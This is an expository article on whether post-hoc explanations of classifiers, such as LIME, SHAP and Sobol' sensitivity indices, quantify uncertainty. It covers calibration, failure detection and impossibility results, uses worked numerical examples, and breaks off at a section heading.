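# Post-hoc explanations of black-box classifiers and whether they quantify uncertainty

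## What would count as quantified uncertainty about a prediction?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as sorting radiographs into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Its developers train it on examples whose correct category they already know. It then labels new inputs, and gets some of them wrong. Many of the most accurate classifiers are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. Researchers in explainable AI try to show which parts of an input a prediction depends on, while researchers in uncertainty quantification try to measure how far a user can rely on the prediction. Users may also treat an explanation as a reason to believe the prediction, for example when a heat map highlights the relevant part of the lung. Whether an explanation can quantify uncertainty depends on what one means by uncertainty, and researchers use the word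 for at least four different things.

### What a classifier reports

Most classifiers first compute a raw score, called a logit, for each category. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*). With two categories, a single number is enough, the log-odds z = log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of label 1. Log-odds of 0 mean even chances, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

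For example, a very small classifier of this kind could take two numbers, x₁ and x₂, compute z = 2x₁ + x₂, and predict label 1 whenever z is above 0. At the input (1, 1), z = 3, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.953. At (0, 0), z = 0 and the probability is 0.5. The prediction to explain is the one at (1, 1), and (0, 0) is the baseline, the reference input used to measure each feature's effect.

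A classifier's confidence is the probability it reports for its own predicted label, such as the 0.953 at (1, 1). In commercial products, the word sometimes refers to other quantities. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited two models that choose among options supplied by the caller. The weights of one, Laya, are public, while customers can only use the other, Jev, by sending queries to its vendor. They found three different formulas labeled "confidence". If a model gives 0.80 to one of five options and 0.05 to each of the others, the formulas produce 0.80, 0.75 and 0.52. Only the 0.80 is a probability that can be compared with how often the model is right.

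### Black boxes and post-hoc explanations

"Black box" has two senses. Auditors use it to describe a kind of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the internal activations and the gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes as an input or a weight changes. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical black-box investigator as an outside regulator called in after an incident, who needs the owner's cooperation to get deeper access. In the explanation literature, the phrase more often refers to complexity, as in *ReasonX* (2026). In this sense, a large neural network is a black box even to an engineer who has every weight. In both senses, a user can get a label and usually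 a probability from the classifier, but cannot directly see how it produced them.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a classifier's behaviour, computed after training. It is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the model as a whole. The two main ways to get one are to query the model and to compute gradients. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) describes the general query-based procedure, which keeps some features of the input, alters or blanks out the others, queries the model again, repeats this for many subsets, and summarises the changes in the output as one number per feature, called its attribution. LIME and Shapley values, two of the best-known techniques, both follow this procedure and need only black-box access. Computing gradients for a neural network normally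 requires access to its internals, and *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) accordingly lists input gradients among the model-specific methods.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that a post-hoc explanation is an output of the explanation method, not of the model, and may misrepresent what the model computed. The prediction and the explanation can therefore each be wrong, and uncertainty about one is not uncertainty about the other.

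### Four questions a doctor might ask

Suppose a hospital's classifier labels a scan "pneumonia" with confidence 0.95, and a doctor asks how uncertain that is.

She may want to know how often the classifier is right when it reports 0.95. If it is right 95 times in 100, the number is a calibrated probability, and she can use it directly in a decision. Brom and Weigang prove a rule for such decisions. If acting on a wrong label costs ten times as much as a human review, the cheapest policy based on confidence alone is to accept labels above 0.9 and send the rest for review. The proof assumes calibration, without which the 0.9 threshold has no particular justification.

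A doctor may prefer a short list of diagnoses that contains the true one at a rate fixed in advance. Conformal prediction produces such a list by trying each candidate label on the new case, scoring how badly it fits, and keeping it unless the score is too large compared with the scores of cases whose labels are known. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, state that the list contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, where α is an error rate the user picks. This guarantee holds for any classifier and any distribution of data, as long as the known cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. But the probability is an average over both the known cases and the new one, so coverage of 90% isn't guaranteed for a particular patient. If one scan in five is hard, lists that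 contain the true diagnosis for 95% of easy scans and 70% of hard ones still have 90% coverage overall.

Another concern is that the label might change if the scanner were set slightly differently. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls a classifier ε-robust at an input if every input within distance ε of it gets the same label, and calls a distance for which a program can establish this a certificate. According to the paper, a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable. If the model is confidently wrong at an input, it stays wrong at every input within the certified distance. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer at the moment of prediction. A certificate can come from a verifier, a program that needs the model's structure and weights, as *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) notes. It can also come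 from randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote over their labels. Smoothing works on a black box, but its guarantee is probabilistic and applies to the new classifier created by the vote, not to the original.

Finally, if the hospital's software shows her which features drove the diagnosis, she may ask how certain those numbers are, which calls for an error bar on the explanation. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) puts a 90% credible interval around each feature's attribution. Narrow intervals separate the important features from the rest, while wide, overlapping ones mean that the ranking could be noise. *φ-Table* (2025) lists several reasons attributions vary, including that the method draws its altered inputs at random and that analysts can choose different background samples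 or fit a different model. These intervals measure uncertainty about the explanation, so an attribution can have a very narrow interval even when the diagnosis is wrong. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) therefore distinguishes this uncertainty from uncertainty about the prediction, and warns that explaining a prediction with high model uncertainty may give users a false sense of confidence.

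### Calibration, and telling right answers from wrong ones

"How likely is this label to be right?" is the question most people have in mind, and calibration makes it exact. Decker and colleagues use the standard definition. Write X for the input, Y for its true label and f(X)_k for the probability that the classifier gives to class k. The classifier is calibrated if, for every class k and every value p,

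P(Y = k | f(X)_k = p) = p.

For a classifier to be calibrated, three in ten of the cases to which it gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.3 must be pneumonia. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use a weaker definition that considers only the predicted class, so that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Both definitions apply to groups of predictions. A single diagnosis is either right or wrong, so we can't tell from that case alone whether 0.8 was the right confidence for it.

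The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n the number overall. The measure has known weaknesses. Brom and Weigang point out that it depends on the choice of bins and comes out too high when bins hold few cases. It also hides the direction of the error, as *V-ECE* (2026) observes: a model is overconfident where its favoured class is less likely than reported and underconfident where it is more likely, and the two can produce the same ECE. And *Beyond ECE* (2026) shows that a handful of very confident mistakes can leave the score low. Jev put a probability of 1.00, after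 rounding, on 728 of its answers in Brom and Weigang's Portuguese test, and four of them were wrong. On average that is excellent, but it is little comfort in those four cases.

Failure detection is a separate task, which aims to rank predictions so that wrong ones come out as less trustworthy than right ones. It is commonly measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly drawn right prediction has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), in defining the measure for its own tests, states that a score with an AUROC of 0.5 carries no information about correctness. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, they need not be probabilities.

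Confidence scores can do well on one of the two properties and poorly on the other, as an invented example shows. A classifier correctly labels 90 of 100 sharp images and 60 of 100 blurred ones, or 150 of 200 overall. Here are three ways to assign confidence to those same labels.

| Confidence on sharp images | Confidence on blurred images | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
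| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |

The confidences in the top row are far too high, but they rank errors just as well as the calibrated ones in the middle row. A right prediction comes from a sharp image with probability 0.6 and a wrong one from a blurred image with probability 0.8, so the right prediction has the higher confidence with probability 0.48. Counting ties as half adds 0.22, for a ranking score of 0.70. The confidences in the bottom row are perfectly calibrated but don't help find mistakes.

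*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) reports a simulation in which two models made identical predictions on 10,000 cases, but the second compressed all its confidences into the range from 0.9 to 1. Calibration error was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, while AUROC was 0.82 for both. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes the opposite failure. A model that assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

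Real systems show milder forms of both. In Brom and Weigang's audit, one version of Laya had an ECE of 0.232 on English requests and Jev had 0.019, but their AUROCs were 0.884 and 0.894. Laya's confidence was much worse calibrated than Jev's, yet nearly as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) found the reverse when it compared Jev on Indonesian and on regional languages of Indonesia. Jev's calibration error was lower on the regional languages in two datasets and not significantly different in the third, because its confidence fell by roughly as much as its accuracy. But in all three datasets, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the regional languages. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found calibration errors between 0.036 and 0.043 for three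 confidence signals, too close to tell apart. Yet one of them, based on agreement among a model's answers, had more than double the resolution of the confidence the model stated in words. Resolution measures how widely the share of right answers varies from one confidence level to another, so a signal without it cannot identify the doubtful cases.

A model's confidence scores can have a fairly high AUROC and still fail to separate many wrong answers from right ones. Yona and colleagues give a typical range of 0.70 to 0.85 for language models answering factual questions. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. Users who withheld its least confident answers to reduce the error rate to 5% would also withhold 52% of its correct answers.

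### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for bad calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds z by a constant T. With two classes, the new probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)). With more classes, the method divides every logit by T before applying softmax. A T above 1 moves the probabilities towards even chances, and a T below 1 moves them towards certainty. The predicted label never changes, because dividing by a positive number does not change which score is largest. Choosing T requires a set of fresh labelled examples.

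Guo and colleagues gave the method its name in this setting and found that the neural networks of 2017 were generally overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. Overconfidence is no longer a safe assumption. The temperatures that Brom and Weigang fitted to versions of Laya ranged from 0.40 to 1.77, and the version with the ECE of 0.232 was underconfident. Dividing by 0.40 reduced its ECE to 0.022.

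Temperature scaling does not require the logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each reported probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the same answer, so a person with black-box access can do it. But this can fail when the probabilities are rounded. Jev returns two decimals, and about three quarters of its answers put exactly 1.00 on one option, which no temperature can change.

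Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling has no effect on failure detection because it does not change the ranking of predictions by confidence. This is exactly true for two classes but only approximately true for three or more, where the scaled confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes. For example, a prediction with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has higher confidence than one with probabilities 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. At T = 0.5, their confidences become 0.51 and 0.57, which reverses their order.

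### Noise in the world and gaps in knowledge

Even a calibrated probability does not show where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, with nothing to indicate which. The right forecast of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both. The uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise in the outcome itself and remains however much one learns. The uncertainty about the trick coin is epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge, and one toss removes it. When the small classifier gives 0.5 at (0, 0), a reader cannot tell from that number alone whether the labels of such inputs really split evenly or the classifier has learned nothing about them.

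There is a standard formula for the split. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, writes it as

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D),

averaged over the possible training data D. H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is, and J stands for the hidden facts that govern the labels. The first term on the right is the unpredictability that would remain if one knew J, which is the aleatoric part. The other is the information that J and the label Y carry about each other, and this is the epistemic part. For the fair coin the whole of the one bit of uncertainty falls in the first term, and for the trick coin in the second.

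The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the choice of model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty treated as irreducible within a given modelling framework, and a richer model may capture a pattern that a simpler one treated as noise. Many textbooks add that epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data will remove, but Young proves that this cannot be a definition alongside the formula. In the counterexample, every training input is 0 and its label is a fair coin flip, while the label at input 1 equals a hidden bit. By the formula, the uncertainty at input 1 is entirely epistemic, yet a million more examples at input 0 would not reduce it. A single labelled example at input 1 would remove it. A radiograph classifier trained only on adults may have a similar problem with a child's chest scan, where a few labelled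 scans of children could help even if another hundred thousand adult scans did not.

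## What do the feature-importance scores of a single prediction measure?

A feature-importance explanation of a single prediction gives each feature a score, called its attribution. For the small classifier z = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1), the attributions of x₁ and x₂ might be 2 and 1, or 0.301 and 0.151, or 0.5 and 0.5. All three pairs are correct SHAP results, and they differ because of choices the user has to make before running the method. The numbers only have a meaning relative to those choices, and the same is true of LIME.

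### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The idea is that even a very complicated classifier may behave almost linearly close to one input. LIME first splits the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It makes several thousand altered copies, each lacking a random selection of the parts: a missing word disappears from the text, and a missing patch turns grey. It queries the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the label in question. Then it fits a linear model g to those probabilities by minimising

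Σ exp(−D²/σ²) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

The sum runs over the copies. For each copy z, f(z) is the classifier's probability, z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts remain, and D is the copy's distance from the original. The user chooses the width σ, and the exponential gives close copies more weight than distant ones. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects a fixed number of parts and reports the coefficients of g for only those parts.

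If a missing feature takes its baseline value of 0, the small classifier's input has only four possible copies, (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The classifier gives them probabilities of 0.953, 0.881, 0.731 and 0.5. If each missing feature halves a copy's weight, the best linear fit has coefficients of 0.275 for x₁ and 0.125 for x₂. If all four copies count equally, the coefficients are 0.301 and 0.151. The coefficients therefore depend on the definition of closeness, even when the classifier stays the same.

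A linear model may also fit the classifier badly. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how closely g matches the classifier on the altered copies and showing users the result. This checks only the explanation, because a linear model can fit a bad classifier perfectly. The check may not be very sensitive either. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared several ways of binning numerical inputs and found that LIME's goodness of fit hardly varied between versions whose attributions differed.

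### SHAP and the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced LIME's adjustable weights with a rule from game theory. The Shapley value, which dates from 1953, is a way to divide the joint winnings of a group among its members. The members join one at a time, in every possible order, and each receives the average amount by which the total rises when he or she joins. In SHAP, the members are features and the total is the classifier's output when only some of the features are known. Write v(S) for the output when the features in the set S are known. With d features, the attribution of feature i is

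φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Two features can be added in only two orders. On the log-odds scale, the small classifier's output is 0 with neither feature known, 2 with x₁ alone, 1 with x₂ alone and 3 with both. Feature x₁ adds 2 in either order and x₂ adds 1, so the attributions equal the classifier's weights. On the probability scale, x₁ adds 0.381 if it comes first but only 0.222 if it comes second, because the curve flattens as the probability approaches 1. These amounts average 0.301. For x₂, the amounts are 0.231 and 0.072, which average 0.151. If a user explains the label instead, coded as 1 or 0, whichever feature comes first changes the label from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing.

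| Output explained | x₁ | x₂ | Sum, apart from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2 | 1 | 3 − 0 |
| Probability | 0.301 | 0.151 | 0.953 − 0.5 |
| Label | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 − 0 |

So x₁ is twice as important as x₂ on the log-odds scale but no more important for the label. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) found that for models of this kind, even the sign of an attribution can differ among the three scales. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also reports that the order of important features differs between log-odds and probabilities.

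The choice between the probability and log-odds scales matters most when a classifier is very confident. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), an audit of seven models of the same type as Jev, gives the example of a text with two redundant cues. Removing one cue lowers the log-odds substantially, from 4.5 to 2.8, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so both cues seem to matter little on the probability scale. When Delaunay planted known rules in the data, log-odds attributions were better than probability attributions at recovering rules in which either of two cues was enough, but worse at recovering rules that required both. On natural text, they brought no consistent benefit.

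### Filling in the absent features

A classifier cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP needs a rule for filling in absent features. In the small example, each absent feature takes the baseline value of 0. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) more generally as the average output over inputs that share the known values, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Because this conditional average is hard to estimate, they approximate it by drawing the absent features from a dataset as if those features were independent of the known ones, or by setting each absent feature to its average.

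These rules can give very different attributions when features are correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data and average 0. If SHAP draws absent features independently, the log-odds attributions are still 2 and 1. Under the conditional definition, knowing either feature reveals the other, so v is 3 once either is known, and each gets 1.5. Even if the classifier ignored x₂ and computed z = 2x₁, the conditional definition would give x₂ an attribution of 1. Conditional attributions measure the information a feature provides about the output, including through other features, whereas attributions from independent draws measure how the classifier uses the feature.

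Calculating the scores exactly requires v for every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each feature added. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, one can draw random orders of the features, switch the features from absent to present one at a time in each order, and average the change in v for each feature. The resulting estimate is right on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders.

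Lundberg and Lee's own approximation, Kernel SHAP, is usually more economical. It uses LIME's regression, but gives a copy with k of its d features present the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces the linear model to match the classifier exactly at the baseline and at the original input. Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression, run over all possible copies, returns the Shapley values. In practice, one samples. Delaunay used at most 512 copies per explanation, which covers every combination only for texts of up to nine words.

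### Completeness, linearity and the missing label

SHAP has two properties that many users regard as marks of reliability. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define them as follows. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where X is drawn from the baseline distribution, which may be a single input such as (0, 0). A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, the attribution of each feature is what it would be if its own function were the whole model. LIME has neither property in general. On the small classifier, its coefficients of 0.275 and 0.125 add up to 0.400 and not to 0.453. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) counts this as a drawback, since a user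 cannot check whether LIME's list leaves anything out.

Completeness ensures that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given way of filling in absent features, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy completeness and two other conditions. The first is that an absent feature gets 0. The second is that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, regardless of which other features are present, that feature's attribution doesn't decrease.

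Completeness only guarantees that the attributions sum to the difference between the classifier's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Adding the baseline's 0.5 to the two probability attributions gives 0.953, which is the confidence the classifier reported. The attributions would have the same sum even if only 60% of inputs like (1, 1) had label 1, because the calculation doesn't use true labels.

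Under special conditions, Shapley values measure evidence about the outcome itself, such as whether a borrower will default. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) proves that they do so if the calculation averages over absent features conditional on the present ones, averages probabilities before taking log-odds, and starts with a model whose probabilities equal the true ones. Someone deciding whether to trust the model's confidence can't assume the last condition.

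### What the scores can reveal

Attributions can still reveal a fault that does not show up in a classifier's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish messages from two online discussion groups, one about Christianity and one about atheism. It classified 94% of the test messages correctly, yet LIME gave large weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. The test messages had the same pattern, so relying on such words worked there too. On 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, accuracy was only 57.3%. A second classifier, trained without many of these words, was less accurate on the test messages (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%).

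LIME's part in this diagnosis was to show that "Posting" strongly affected the output. A person had to recognise that the word has nothing to do with religion. The 57.3% figure came from web pages whose subject Ribeiro and colleagues already knew, not from the explanations. The weights were a good reason to distrust the classifier, but they didn't give the probability that it had mislabelled any particular message.

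### Inputs that never occur

LIME and SHAP both query the classifier on inputs unlike any it will receive in use, such as a photograph with grey patches. If SHAP fills in part of a ten-year-old's medical record with values from randomly chosen patients, it may create a record of a child who has smoked for thirty years. The classifier's output for that record affects the attributions, even though no training example showed the correct output and the classifier's probabilities may be badly calibrated on such inputs.

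*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that drawing absent features independently of the known ones often produces combinations that could never occur. Drawing each absent feature independently of all the others makes this worse, but the analysts in its study rated the explanations from this variant the clearest. With text, Delaunay had to choose between deleting words, which keeps the text fairly natural, and replacing them with a placeholder, which preserves the positions of the other words but introduces a symbol that some of the models never saw in their initial training. Sampling more copies doesn't solve this problem, because the new ones are just as unnatural. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note more generally in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

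### Different methods, different answers

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple records, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. On news articles, with words as features, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same positions. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much better on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but they used the same patches as features there, so this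 agreement is weak evidence that either was right.

Two methods can give different scores for the same prediction and both be correct. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies its two inputs, so that its output at (1, 1) is 1. With (0, 0) as the baseline, each feature gets a score of ½. With (1, 0) as the baseline, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, because only x₂ has changed. Each pair of scores correctly describes the change from its own baseline. Krishna and colleagues found that practitioners had no principled way to choose between methods that disagree. In 86% of the responses to their user study, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

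The ranking can be unstable even with a single method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining the model from a different random starting point changed which feature SHAP ranked first in 68% of 77 public datasets. When two features carry nearly the same information, models of similar quality may rely on either one. A lender could then get two different main reasons for refusing the same loan, even if SHAP describes each model correctly.

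### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions from a complete and linear method generally cannot support two inferences that people often draw from them, both of which go beyond a difference from a baseline. If income has a positive attribution in a loan decision, an applicant cannot generally conclude that a higher income would improve the chance of approval. If a feature's attribution is zero, an auditor cannot generally conclude that the model ignores that feature.

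They treat the inference as a statistical test. Take an input x, one feature j and a distance δ. The user wants to know which of two patterns the output follows as feature j moves up to δ from its present value. For example, pattern A might be a rise and pattern B a fall. The user sees the attributions and may apply any rule to them, including one that involves flipping a coin. Specificity is the probability that the user accepts A when A is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects A when B is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that follow the pattern. The theorem states that

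specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the attributions and rejects A with probability 0.3 has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. These values reach the limit on what any rule based on the attributions can guarantee.

The theorem assumes that feature j can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values more than δ away. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that follow either pattern near x and are piecewise linear further out. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption, since ReLU networks, a very common type, compute piecewise linear functions.

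The proof relies on changing the model far from x. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, completeness and linearity fix the attribution of feature j as fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline. Changing fⱼ only far from x shifts this average, so the attribution can be given any value while fⱼ stays the same near x.

For example, take a single feature with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0. Let f fall in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to −0.2 at 0.8, then climb with slope 1 back to 0 at the input. Its attribution is f(1) − f(0) = 0. Its mirror image, −f, also has an attribution of 0. Near the input, f is rising and −f is falling, but a user who sees only the zero can't tell them apart. If the user's rule rejects "rising" with probability h after a zero, it does so for both functions. Specificity is then at most 1 − h and sensitivity at most h, so their sum is at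 most 1, which gives the theorem.

Real models may not be worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for the simple functions axⁿ − x, where a comes from a normal distribution. With suitable baselines, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of them tabular and three of them images. They trained ten neural networks on each and computed attributions for 20 test inputs. One task, recourse, was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. To get the true answer, they moved the feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and queried the network. The other task, detecting spurious features, was to tell whether such movements had an unusually large effect on the output. In almost every experiment, SHAP did about as well as random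 guessing. So did integrated gradients, another complete and linear method, which adds up gradients along a line from the baseline to the input. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, all the methods were close to guessing.

### Where the theorem does not apply, and what to do where it does

For a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so all the methods in the experiments recover the model's behaviour. This is why the attributions of 2 and 1 are reliable for the small classifier's log-odds. For infinitesimal changes, the gradient gives the right answer by definition, but SHAP may still give a wrong one because it also depends on how the model behaves at the baseline. The theorem does not cover LIME or features with only a few possible values, such as whether "Posting" appears in a message. Its proof also leaves out the conditional version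 of SHAP, for which Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result. A user who knows more about the model than that it belongs to some rich class might be able to do better than guessing, but the experiments suggest that ordinary training on real data doesn't by itself give the model enough extra structure for this.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model about it. To find out whether the small classifier would still predict label 1 if x₁ fell from 1 to 0, one can query it at (0, 1). It returns a probability of 0.731, so the label stays the same. For a range of changes, one can query the model at random points in that range. If the output's rate of change has a known limit, any region where the output differs noticeably must have a certain minimum size, and with enough random queries, at least one will almost certainly land there.

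The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels of a watermark and a model whose output changes no faster than its input. They estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 queries to have a better than 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in those pixels can shift the output by more than 1%.

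## What do global importance and sensitivity analysis measure?

LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time, whereas global methods describe how a model's output depends on each input across a range of cases. Many global methods come from sensitivity analysis, a field that developed around computer simulations, such as climate and economic models, whose inputs are known only roughly. The field defines its subject in terms of uncertainty, so its methods are natural candidates for explanations that also quantify uncertainty.

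### Spreading uncertainty and dividing it up

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two tasks that modellers often confuse. Uncertainty analysis measures how uncertain a model's output is. The analyst chooses a probability distribution for the uncertain inputs, draws many sets of values from it, runs the model on each set and looks at the spread of the results. Sensitivity analysis divides that spread among the inputs, for example by attributing 70% of the variation to one input alone.

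In the small classifier z = 2x₁ + x₂, suppose x₁ and x₂ vary independently, each with variance 1. The variance of the log-odds z is then 2² + 1² = 5. x₁ contributes 4 and x₂ contributes 1, so their shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The shares depend on the assumed distribution as well as on the classifier. If x₂ had a variance of 4, each input would contribute half, although the classifier would be the same.

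### Changing one input at a time

A common shortcut is to hold every input at a typical value, vary one of them, record the change in the output, and repeat for each of the others. The results are easy to interpret because any change in the output must come from the input that was varied. But the method misses interactions, which are effects that depend on two or more inputs together. For example, if a fire alarm sounds only when both smoke and heat are high, an analyst who starts from a cool, clear room and raises one at a time will never set it off, and may conclude that neither matters.

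The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and colleagues picture the possible inputs as a cube with the typical case at its centre. Moving one input at a time never leaves the sphere that just touches the cube's faces, and with ten inputs that sphere fills only 0.25% of the cube. In their review of highly cited papers, they found that many analyses varied the inputs one at a time. They make an exception for models known to be linear, and the small classifier is linear on the log-odds scale.

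### Sobol' indices

Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', measure each input's effect while all the others vary too. They start from an identity that holds for any output Y and any input Xᵢ:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) + E[Var(Y | Xᵢ)].

The first term on the right measures how much the average output moves as Xᵢ changes. The other is the variance that remains, on average, once Xᵢ is known. Dividing the first term by the whole variance gives the first-order index,

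Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y),

which is the expected fraction of the variance that would disappear if one learned Xᵢ.

To capture interactions, one continues with pairs of inputs. Knowing both Xᵢ and Xⱼ may explain more variance than their separate effects add up to, and the surplus is the variance due to their interaction, Vᵢⱼ. If the inputs are independent, the whole variance splits into such pieces:

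Var(Y) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…d.

The total index of an input adds up every piece that involves it, alone or in combination. These are exactly the pieces that still vary when all the other inputs, written X₋ᵢ, stay fixed, so

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y).

An input with a total index near 0 could be set to any typical value without much effect on the output.

The log-odds of the small classifier involve no interaction, so both kinds of index equal 0.8 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂. The predicted label does involve an interaction, because x₂ can change it only when x₁ is fairly close to 0. If both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the indices for the label can be calculated exactly.

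| Output | First-order, x₁ and x₂ | Interaction | Total, x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| Label (0 or 1) | 0.59 and 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.87 and 0.41 |

Halving all the log-odds, which is temperature scaling with T = 2, reduces the two contributions to the variance from 4 and 1 to 1 and 0.25, so their shares remain 0.8 and 0.2. The indices for the label don't change either, since no label changes. But the classifier's confidence at (1, 1) falls from 0.953 to 0.818, and the two versions cannot both be calibrated on the same data. The indices for the probability would shift a little, because the logistic curve is closer to a straight line over the smaller range of log-odds, but the shift would be the same whether halving had improved or worsened calibration.

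### Estimating the indices from queries

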